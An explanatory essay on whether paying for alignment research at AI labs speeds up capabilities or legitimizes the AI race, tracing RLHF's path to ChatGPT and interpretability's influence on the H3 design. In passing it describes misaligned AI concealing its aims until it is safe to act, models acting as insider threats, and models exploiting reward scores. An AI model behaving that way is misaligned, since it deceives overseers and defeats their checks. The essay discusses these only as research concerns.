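# Alignment funding at AI companies: the capabilities spillover and legitimization objections

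## What are the two objections to paying for alignment research at AI companies?

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, whatever people use them for. A handful of companies, usually called labs, do a great deal of both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train some of the most powerful models in the world and also employ people to keep those models safe.

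Most people who worry about advanced AI want more alignment research, but there are two objections to paying for it at AI companies. The capabilities spillover objection is that safety work has made AI systems more capable and easier to sell, which has left less time to make them safe. The legitimization objection is that safety teams lend respectability to an AI race that ought to stop.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it

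The border between alignment and capabilities is blurry. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* defines AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world, but work done for that purpose can also improve capabilities. The survey covers "iterative alignment", which means nudging a model into shape by optimising its output. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a lab trains a model to produce the outputs that people rate highly. At most labs, this is done by the post-training teams, who also turn a raw model into a usable product. Arb Research puts their number at more than 500 "in some sense". The border is even less clear at Meta, which describes safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research.

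The labs pay their safety staff from the same money that funds the rest of their work. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft and SoftBank have invested in OpenAI, and Google owns Google DeepMind. Philanthropies and governments also fund alignment research, mostly outside the labs. UK AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, has raised £27 million since July 2025 and made its first 60 awards. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. For comparison, Google DeepMind declared spending of £1.3 billion in 2024, excluding most of the computing behind its Gemini models.

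So an outsider who wants to support alignment research at a lab will seldom donate to the lab. They are more likely to invest in the lab that seems most careful, take a job on its safety team, or press it to spend more of its own money on safety. The two objections apply to all of these.

The safety teams are small. Arb Research tabulated the safety team's share of all staff at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) and found that the highest share was under 5% and the lowest under 1%. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. One summary of the column gives the count as about 373 people at four labs, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and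 related work grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open jobs over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Job postings are a poor guide to current staff, but they show where a company wants to grow.

All of these counts depend on who is included. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the entire field, inside and outside the labs, had about 620 full-time technical researchers in 2025, more than the 484 that an older model had predicted. If that total included all of the 500 or more people doing iterative alignment, at most about 120 researchers would be left for all other technical safety work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, compared the share of each lab's published research that concerns safety, but it mixes Google DeepMind's indexed papers with posts on the other companies' websites, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlap.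 Neither headcounts nor publications measure computing power, which is a large part of a lab's spending.

### Rival plans agree on the need for more

People who disagree on most other questions in AI policy agree that the field of alignment research is too small. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China strike a verifiable deal to slow AI development. According to the group's *AI 2040* announcement, the deal delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at every mental task, from 2030 to 2040, which gives alignment research time to catch up. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, describes putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment during the delay, most of them supplied by AI systems.

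The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, wants a full international halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted the treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They suggested that governments might lift the halt only once a strong alignment field has a years-long record of solving problems. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also describes the halt as time to research how to design superhuman minds safely.

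Both plans therefore need a much larger alignment field than exists now. The two objections concern whether to build that field inside companies that are racing one another.

### The spillover objection

Set out as premises, the capabilities spillover objection runs as follows.

1. Some work done for safety raises the general capability of AI systems, or makes them easier to sell.
2. More capable or more profitable systems bring dangerous ones nearer.
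3. The time lost can outweigh the safety gained.

The conclusion is that paying for alignment research at a lab can leave the world less safe than not paying for it.

A model that ignores its instructions is both unsafe and a bad product, so a method that fixes this improves both safety and the product. But plenty of safety work has no such commercial use. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of Plan A, says he expects safety to require extra money and time, much as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. Safety work that adds cost or delay will tend to slow a lab down.

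In that interview, Kokotajlo made another point that supports the objection. He most fears hidden failures, in which a capable, misaligned system might understand its situation and conceal its aims until concealment no longer mattered. Customers complain about failures they can see, so if he is right, the safety work with the most commercial value may do the least about the danger that motivates the field. Iterative alignment is the obvious candidate for such work. Arb Research lists the assumptions under which it would be enough for much more powerful systems, including that a model will find it hard to deceive its makers on the first attempt. Whether someone credits the work with a lot of safety or very little will depend on whether they accept those assumptions.

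Safety work could bring dangerous systems nearer by a technical route or a commercial one. Technically, better methods reduce the computing power a lab needs to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls about threefold each year, and that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it 7.2-fold on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The transformer did not come out of safety research, so this figure shows how much one published idea can do, not how large spillovers from safety work have been. Commercially, a product that people will pay for brings in revenue, which a lab can spend on chips and researchers.

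How much nearer the work brings that date depends on what would have happened anyway. If a rival team would have found the same method four months later, the safety team has brought the date forward by four months at most. The difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work is its counterfactual effect, and most disagreements about spillover are about the size of this effect.

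The time lost to an alignment project can outweigh the safety gained from it. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous systems are ten years away and the alignment field makes one unit of progress a year, so it will have ten units when they arrive. A project adds half a unit but also brings the systems forward by a year. The field then has nine units of ordinary progress plus the project's half unit, or 9.5 in all, so the world is worse prepared even though the research succeeded. If the project had brought the systems forward by only three months, the total would have been 10.25 and the money would have been well spent.

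### The legitimization objection

The legitimization objection does not depend on any technical side effect.

1. Safety teams make the race to build ever more powerful AI look responsible.
2. A race that looks responsible meets less pressure to stop.
3. So money for a safety team can do harm even if the team's research is good.

A small alignment team may be enough to reassure a lab's staff, investors and customers, and the governments that could regulate it, since few outsiders know the headcount. Labs also tend to publish the research alongside their products. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models, run to 60 pages and now contain a large part of its public safety work. A reader could fairly take such a document as evidence of diligence, part of the launch, or both.

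The step from looking responsible to facing less pressure is the easier one to dispute, because safety staff at AI companies also publish findings that alarm people. For example, Anthropic's researchers have written about how language models could act as insider threats to the organisations that deploy them. Whether a safety team reassures people more than it alarms them is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between customers and legislators.

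The legitimization objection also depends on there being some pressure for a halt that a safety team could weaken. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to impose one. Someone who thinks a halt will never happen can dismiss the objection, because on that view there is no chance of a halt for the safety team to reduce. MIRI answers that political will is often absent until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis or near miss could produce it quickly. For anyone who finds that plausible, even a modest reassuring effect matters, because it might influence governments when they are deciding whether to impose a halt.

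The legitimization objection applies even when the research is excellent, because good work, if anything, reassures people more than bad work does. A donor who is satisfied that a lab's alignment team is first-rate need not worry that her money will be wasted, but the team's reputation could still help its employer keep racing.

### Why neither objection depends on the other

Two imaginary projects show that the faults can come apart.

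In one case, a lab's safety researchers want to stop a model from straying and doing damage, and they find a training method that keeps it following its instructions over long tasks. The method also makes the model much better at writing software. The company releases the improvement without explaining it or mentioning safety, so legislators and customers don't think better of the company's conduct. The project has a capabilities spillover but doesn't legitimize the company.

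In the other case, the harm comes entirely from legitimization. A lab hires mathematicians to study when a person could justifiably trust a system much smarter than she is. Their theorems are correct and may matter a great deal one day, but they don't affect how anyone trains models now, and they don't bring in subscribers. When a parliament debates a moratorium, the company's lobbyists describe the mathematicians' work to the committee, several members decide that the industry has the problem under control, and the bill fails.

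The two objections call for different remedies. Keeping the training method secret would limit its spread to rivals but would do nothing about the lobbyists. Moving the mathematicians to a university would deprive the lobbyists of a talking point, but any lab could still read about the training method once the university published it.

Both objections can apply to the same case. Spillover includes extra money and people as well as extra capability, so if a safety team's reputation persuades investors to put more money into a lab, legitimization has caused spillover.

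### Differential progress

The usual case for funding alignment research rests on differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities so that safety is further along by the time AI reaches any given level of ability. The order in which advances arrive matters much more than the date. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement described Plan A in almost these terms, as slowing AI only insofar as this lets alignment research outpace general AI research.

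A society can pursue differential progress by speeding up alignment or by slowing down capabilities. Someone who funds a lab's safety team hopes to speed up alignment without affecting capabilities. The spillover objection is that the money speeds up both and may widen the gap between them. The legitimization objection is that the money supports alignment research but makes it harder for society to slow capabilities down.

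The invented numbers above can be extended to this case. Plan A puts the chance of something like its slowdown at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours, and in its scenario the slowdown adds ten years. The expected gain is therefore between half a year and two years. If the reassuring effect of safety teams lowered that chance by five percentage points, the expected loss would be half a year, enough to cancel out a project that added half a unit of progress. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could as easily be zero or raise the chance of a slowdown.

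Assuming a steady rate of progress is also a generous simplification. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade of purely human research would be enough, and hopes instead for vast numbers of trustworthy AI researchers late in the process. On that view, losing a year from the end of a slowdown would do far more harm than a year of work today could make up for. The counter-argument is that nobody can rely on those AI researchers' results until the AIs are trustworthy, and making them trustworthy is the job of the alignment research that people do now, much of it at the labs.

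## Did reinforcement learning from human feedback speed up the AI race?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example in arguments about capabilities spillover. Alignment researchers at OpenAI adapted it to language models, and the company later used it in ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 drew a great deal of money and competition into AI. Most people who argue about RLHF accept that history but disagree about how much of the investment and competition RLHF caused, and how soon somebody else would have produced the same thing.

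### How the method works

A lab first pretrains a language model by training it to predict the next word across a vast amount of internet text. This gives the model a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks. OpenAI's GPT-3, pretrained in 2020, responded to a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece by writing three more story requests, presumably because one writing prompt often follows another on the web.

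*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI's alignment team tried to fix this by training models called InstructGPT in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. The team used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single score.
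3. The fine-tuned model then practised on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the fine-tuned model towards answers that scored well.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it scores answer A at $r_A$ and answer B at $r_B$, the training method treats the gap between them as a prediction about people:

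$$P(\text{a person prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a contractor will prefer either one. A one-point gap raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point gap raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' rankings as closely as possible. The contractors therefore judge only a limited sample of answers, and the reward model can score as many others as the lab wants.

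The scores only approximate human judgement, so a model trained against them for too long will start to produce answers that score well but people dislike. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted from its supervised version.

### Why alignment researchers worked on it

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people judge a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train the model to act in ways they judge well.

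He expected simple versions of RLHF to have problems. People find it hard to judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a system could behave well until it was able to do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. The remedies that interested him, such as having AI systems help the human judges, still need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical for mundane reasons, so they took little interest in the deeper difficulties. He worked on RLHF to remove that objection.

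The early experiments taught simple behaviours to simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Christiano tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and in 2018 started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019, and a follow-up refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the team that produced InstructGPT.

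Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, doubts that the safety rationale guided this work for long. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) calls the papers impressive engineering but argues that a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same. Christiano, Irving and Leike all justified RLHF as a step towards better ways of overseeing AI, but Ngo thinks that, to a first approximation, those better ways never came.

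Christiano concedes part of this. In the comments under his post, he wrote that he had expected debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge, to start working on a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up research had to wait for bigger models. People could therefore have worked on approaches that succeed at a smaller scale until someone did RLHF anyway. Christiano finds this the most compelling argument against the value of the RLHF work.

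Sam Marks, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI work people cannot easily check, still thinks RLHF was the right place to start. In a reply to Ngo's essay, Marks pointed out that if debate seemed to work, nobody could tell whether the debating or the human ratings were responsible unless someone had already studied the ratings alone. That is a good reason to do RLHF before debate, but not necessarily as early as 2019. The timing was unlucky for differential progress, because RLHF brought commercial gains with models the size of GPT-3, while much of the safety research it was meant to allow needed larger ones.

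### What the InstructGPT experiments found

Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Contractors then compared answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had not used in training. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. This held even when the team gave GPT-3 worked examples to help it follow instructions. When the models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time.

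Fine-tuning GPT-3 with human feedback took little computing power compared with pretraining it. Pretraining used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model used 4.9, or about 0.1% as much, and the reinforcement learning version used 60, or about 1.6%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make a model helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size. They suggested that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective at that point than training larger models.

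The InstructGPT paper drew attention outside alignment. A blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended it to people who cared only about capabilities, on the grounds that it offered equal performance with about 100 times fewer parameters.

"Equal performance" overstates the result, because the comparison measured which answers people liked. RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They recovered most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, but InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading tests. GPT-3 could also do many of the things InstructGPT did, such as answering questions about computer code, if a user prompted it carefully enough. RLHF seems mostly to have made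 existing abilities easier to use, which is still a spillover by the commercial route, since people pay for abilities they can use.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted the alignment tax to be low. They argued that a method with a high tax might not be adopted, and that people would then have a reason to use more capable models that nobody had aligned. The argument is sensible, but a researcher who accepts it will choose methods that companies are glad to use, and those are also the methods most likely to bring in revenue.

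The safety results were more mixed than the preference results. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic it was much more toxic. It was no less biased on the two bias tests. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm. They had prioritized helpfulness in training and postponed the harder question of when a model should refuse.

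A year later, other researchers proposed a common scale for gains of this kind. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as the extra training compute that would have improved performance by the same amount. If teaching a model to use a web browser raises its test score as much as five times the training compute would have, the gain is fivefold. They surveyed five types of enhancement:

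- teaching a model to use tools
- better ways of prompting it
- scaffolding, meaning software that organises its work into steps
- selecting the best of several answers
- generating better training data

Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

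RLHF is not on that list, so these figures don't estimate its value, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. But the figures do show that cheap changes after pretraining commonly rivaled a large increase in scale, as happened with InstructGPT. By Scher and colleagues' figure, the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so a fivefold gain would be worth about a year and a half of ordinary progress, though only on the tasks a technique helps with. Different enhancements improve different tasks, so their gains can't be added together to measure a speed-up of AI in general.

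### How the method reached ChatGPT and its rivals

Ngo gives the most detailed account of how RLHF spread. By 2021, when Ngo joined OpenAI, John Schulman was working there on WebGPT, which let GPT models browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project, because a model that can look things up should be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. ChatGPT was built with much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. Someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". The team kept the question-and-answer format and RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

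Ngo is relying on his own memory and on what a colleague told him, so some details could be wrong. Christiano also believes that Schulman's team built ChatGPT, but he thinks Schulman would have built it, or something equally good, without any earlier RLHF research. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3.

Safety arguments also played a part in making the models bigger. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team and now heads Anthropic, led the effort to scale up to GPT-3. Ngo reports that Amodei justified this in significant part by saying that alignment research needed stronger models. Irving supported him, and Christiano, as Ngo understands it, opposed the strategy internally. Christiano has since written that the main argument for a negative impact is that people motivated by safety helped to train language models at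 all, and that RLHF matters less.

Irving was central to DeepMind's work on large language models and RLHF. Ngo, who worked there from 2018, recalls that its few language projects at that time were set in game-like worlds, because the people thinking about general intelligence believed it needed some kind of body. Irving arrived from OpenAI and urged colleagues to take large language models seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind fine-tuned with RLHF and presented as alignment research. According to Ngo, Sparrow was important for the later development of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. He later said that the raw models were not very compelling to talk to and that a real chatbot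 needed RLHF.

Anthropic followed a similar path. Its first paper, in 2021, proposed studying alignment in language assistants and set the goal of making them helpful, honest and harmless, a framework that Ouyang and colleagues also adopted. Ngo objects that hardly any such assistants existed then, so Anthropic was inventing the systems it proposed to align. A second paper, in 2022, trained an assistant with RLHF. However, Ngo credits Anthropic with holding back its chatbot, Claude, until after ChatGPT came out.

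By the end of 2022, three companies had used RLHF to build assistants, and in all three the work depended on people who had been at OpenAI or shared its safety team's ideas. This makes it harder to argue that someone else would have done the work anyway, because, as Ngo notes, that person would most likely have been another researcher who gave alignment as a reason and also expected to be replaceable. Without the whole group, much might have been different, even if losing any one of them would have changed little.

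Irving, who later left for UK AISI, said in a statement quoted by Ngo that technical safety work in labs both improves safety and speeds up AI progress overall. He thinks the arguments for doing this work are correct in many cases, but he found them uncomfortable to live with day to day.

### Would supervised fine-tuning have done as well?

RLHF research added little to the AI race if a lab could have built ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, which Christiano thinks is roughly true. He wrote that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good example dialogues. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it talked directly to ordinary users, anyone could easily try it, and people had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He expected them to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

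Ngo answers with the InstructGPT result, in which contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model to one with 175 billion. He adds that the larger model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which would make the result a direct refutation of Christiano, but this is a misreading. Ouyang and colleagues compared the smaller model with GPT-3 as it came out of pretraining, with and without worked examples in the prompt, so the result doesn't show how reinforcement learning compares with supervised learning.

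In the same experiments, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had supervised fine-tuning, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on what the team got from its demonstrations. But the team had trained on only about 13,000 demonstration prompts, and a lab without RLHF could have paid for many more. Christiano's claim is about what a serious effort of that kind would have achieved, which these experiments did not test.

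Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, has raised a different doubt about the InstructGPT comparison. According to Ngo, she argues that the same contractors supplied the training judgements and then rated the model, so the result was probably overfitted to their tastes. To check for this, Ouyang and colleagues hired new contractors who had produced no training data, and these preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also divided the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the rankings of the groups they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. Overfitting to particular individuals therefore looks small, but the new contractors came from the same agencies as the old ones, so the general public's preference for InstructGPT could still have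 been weaker.

Two models that OpenAI released in 2022 come closer to a fair test. According to commenters under Christiano's post, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. They said it trained text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested "real but modest" effects. Users in the thread disagreed. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found it unimpressive, then tried ChatGPT on its release day and thought it much better at dialogue. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying.

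Even a careful comparison of these two models would have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have pretrained them on different data or improved the later one in other ways. Text-davinci-002 is also an odd baseline for a world without RLHF, because it was trained on examples that people had rated highly. One commenter argued that this counts as RLHF, broadly defined. Comparing them shows at most how much the reward model and PPO added once OpenAI was already collecting human ratings.

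Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published his post, thought the matter was settled by a third product, the Bing chatbot known as Sydney. Microsoft released it in early 2023, and it became notorious for bizarre and hostile replies. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. On that basis Habryka called Sydney economically unviable and concluded that RLHF had determined whether a product could be sold. Ngo repeats the point but states as fact what was then a guess. A commenter under Christiano's post replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, an early Google model that also had no RLHF, did not.

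Branwen added that average scores on tame tests may be a poor guide to how a product performs with hostile users. Another commenter similarly guessed that RLHF helps only modestly in producing good answers and rather more in avoiding bad ones. That guess fits the evidence better than either side's opening position. A company that offers a chatbot to millions of people worries most about its worst answers, so RLHF probably contributed more to ChatGPT than the modest gains in side-by-side tests suggest. But Habryka's original claim that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 goes too far because, as Christiano pointed out, the underlying model had also become significantly more capable.

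### From ten billion dollars to a number of weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He also thought that rivals would not have built a similar system soon, since about a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any other capabilities lab building an RLHF system, except for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The gap was actually longer, since GPT-3 dates from 2020, and this strengthens his argument. DeepMind's Sparrow weakens it slightly, although Irving's role there means that Sparrow was hardly independent of the OpenAI work.

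Christiano at first found $10 billion totally unreasonable, but part of the disagreement was about what they were counting. Habryka meant all investment in AI in 2023 by start-ups, large companies and governments, which he put at $200–500 billion. He estimated that this total varies by about 50% with market conditions and the success of products, and that about half of that variation comes from products. ChatGPT would then have to account for 8–20% of the $50–125 billion in product-driven variation to reach $10 billion. He thought this was plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

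Christiano had also objected that if people credited every important event in AI this generously, the effects would add up to far more than the variation to be explained. He later corrected himself in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent effects add, so 100 separate events that each moved investment by $10 billion would together produce a typical swing of only $100 billion.

Once he understood the total, Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2–5%. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. His overall estimate for the ChatGPT release was one to four weeks.

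Neither man showed a derivation, but a rough model gives a similar answer. Suppose that general AI arrives when the world's total spending on AI reaches some fixed sum. An extra $10 billion spent in 2023 then brings the date forward by the time the industry would take to spend $10 billion just before general AI arrives. If the industry is spending $350 billion a year at that point, that is about ten days. If it is spending three times as much, it is about three and a half days.

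Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would do more harm than Christiano estimated, because a good deal of it would go directly towards general AI. Much other AI money goes into applications, and he had previously guessed that a dollar spent there speeds up general AI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on it directly. He therefore multiplied the effect by three to five. He also allowed for early investment attracting more, and for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. His final estimate was a speedup of 8–16 weeks. Multiplying Christiano's one to four weeks by three to five gives 3–20 weeks, so most of the remaining gap between their estimates is due to how much of the new money they thought would go towards general AI.

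These are estimates for ChatGPT as a whole. If half of its impact came from RLHF, Habryka's figures imply that RLHF accounts for at least four to eight weeks. In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano estimated only the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020. His wild guess was that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

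These estimates rest on guesses about the size of the industry. One commenter doubted that the major companies could usefully spend more than about $50 billion between them in 2023. In the rough model above, $10 billion equals about ten weeks at that rate of spending. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after UBS analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

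The previous section's invented figure of one unit of alignment progress a year lets us compare the lost weeks with the safety gained. At that rate, the field would lose 0.02 to 0.08 units on Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks, and 0.15 to 0.3 units on Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks. Early RLHF research was therefore worth doing if it taught the field more than it would otherwise have learned in that time, somewhere between a week and four months. Losing the same time near the end, when the field should be much larger, would mean losing more progress. Christiano would count the loss as smaller, because he thinks some of the progress RLHF brought forward would otherwise have come later in a more sudden burst.

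Both men thought the number of people and companies that ChatGPT drew into the field could matter more than the calendar time lost. Habryka was especially worried about Microsoft and Google, which he considered less careful than the labs then in the lead, and he expected regulation to be much harder once both were committed to the race. A commenter suggested that regulation could instead become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors and a run of startling AI products might make the public more willing to regulate. Neither of them tried to quantify the effect.

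### What RLHF does in 2026

InstructGPT improved on a raw pretrained model, and a lab can make that jump only once. RLHF is now routine work for the labs' post-training teams, and at some labs people do a smaller share of it than before. Ngo describes how Anthropic first replaced human ratings with AI ratings in part of its training, then increasingly delegated the checking to AI systems. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a current model's usefulness still comes from people ranking answers.

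Christiano predicted in 2023 that RLHF would become more important to companies over time, and that it would also become more certain that someone would do it regardless of what alignment researchers chose. Marks wrote in 2026 that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and he thinks it basically inevitable that progress on alignment will speed up commercialisation. But in his view, labs still compete on intelligence far more than on alignment.

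Commercial teams now have strong reasons to improve RLHF themselves, so a safety researcher who joins them probably speeds up the race much less than Christiano or Irving did. For the same reason, she probably adds less to safety too.

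## Has interpretability research made AI systems more capable?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Training produces a model with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, but no explanation of what any of them do. The most ambitious branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, aims to break a network down into algorithms that people can follow and to trace each one to particular parameters. Other researchers use tools that take less effort, such as probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate, for example, how likely its answer is to be false. The safety argument is that a misaligned model could write reassuring text but would be less likely to mislead someone who could inspect the computation behind it.

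The same knowledge could make models more capable in several ways:

- A researcher who knows why one network design works can build a better one.
- A lab that sees what a network learns at each stage can cut wasted training.
- Engineers can trace a fault to its cause instead of retraining and hoping.
- Operators can steer a model by adjusting its internal activity as it runs.
- Developers can use an internal signal, such as a probe's output, as a reward in training.

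The best-documented case concerns the design of new networks.

### The tests that H3 and Hyena borrowed

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word in the text and copy whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", an induction head helps the model write "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues argued that this kind of copying accounts for most of a transformer's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

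Transformers process text with attention, which compares every word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models keep a running summary instead, and their computation grows only a little faster than the length of the text. But they had performed worse than transformers on language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

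Fu and colleagues tested existing state space models on two toy tasks. In the induction head task, a model read 30 symbols and had to recall the one that had followed a special marker. In associative recall, it read pairs such as a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1, then one of the letters again, and had to give that letter's partner. These models did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare symbols that are far apart.

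"Hungry Hungry Hippos" introduced a new layer, H3, designed to recall earlier symbols and compare symbols across a text. One component stores recent symbols, and another can hold a symbol for the rest of the text. Multiplying their outputs by the input lets the layer check for a match. For example, to remember that "a" goes with 3, the layer stores the 3 only if the symbol just before it was "a", and outputs it only when "a" appears again.

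In the table of results below, the toy-task scores come from two-layer models, and the language scores from 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
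| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) describes H3 as essentially the Gated State Spaces mechanism with an extra multiplication and a short-range filter, added because the older design failed at recall. The comparison is therefore a fairly clean test, and the toy tasks seem to have identified a weakness in recall that matters for language modeling. But they did not always predict language performance, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks and better on language.

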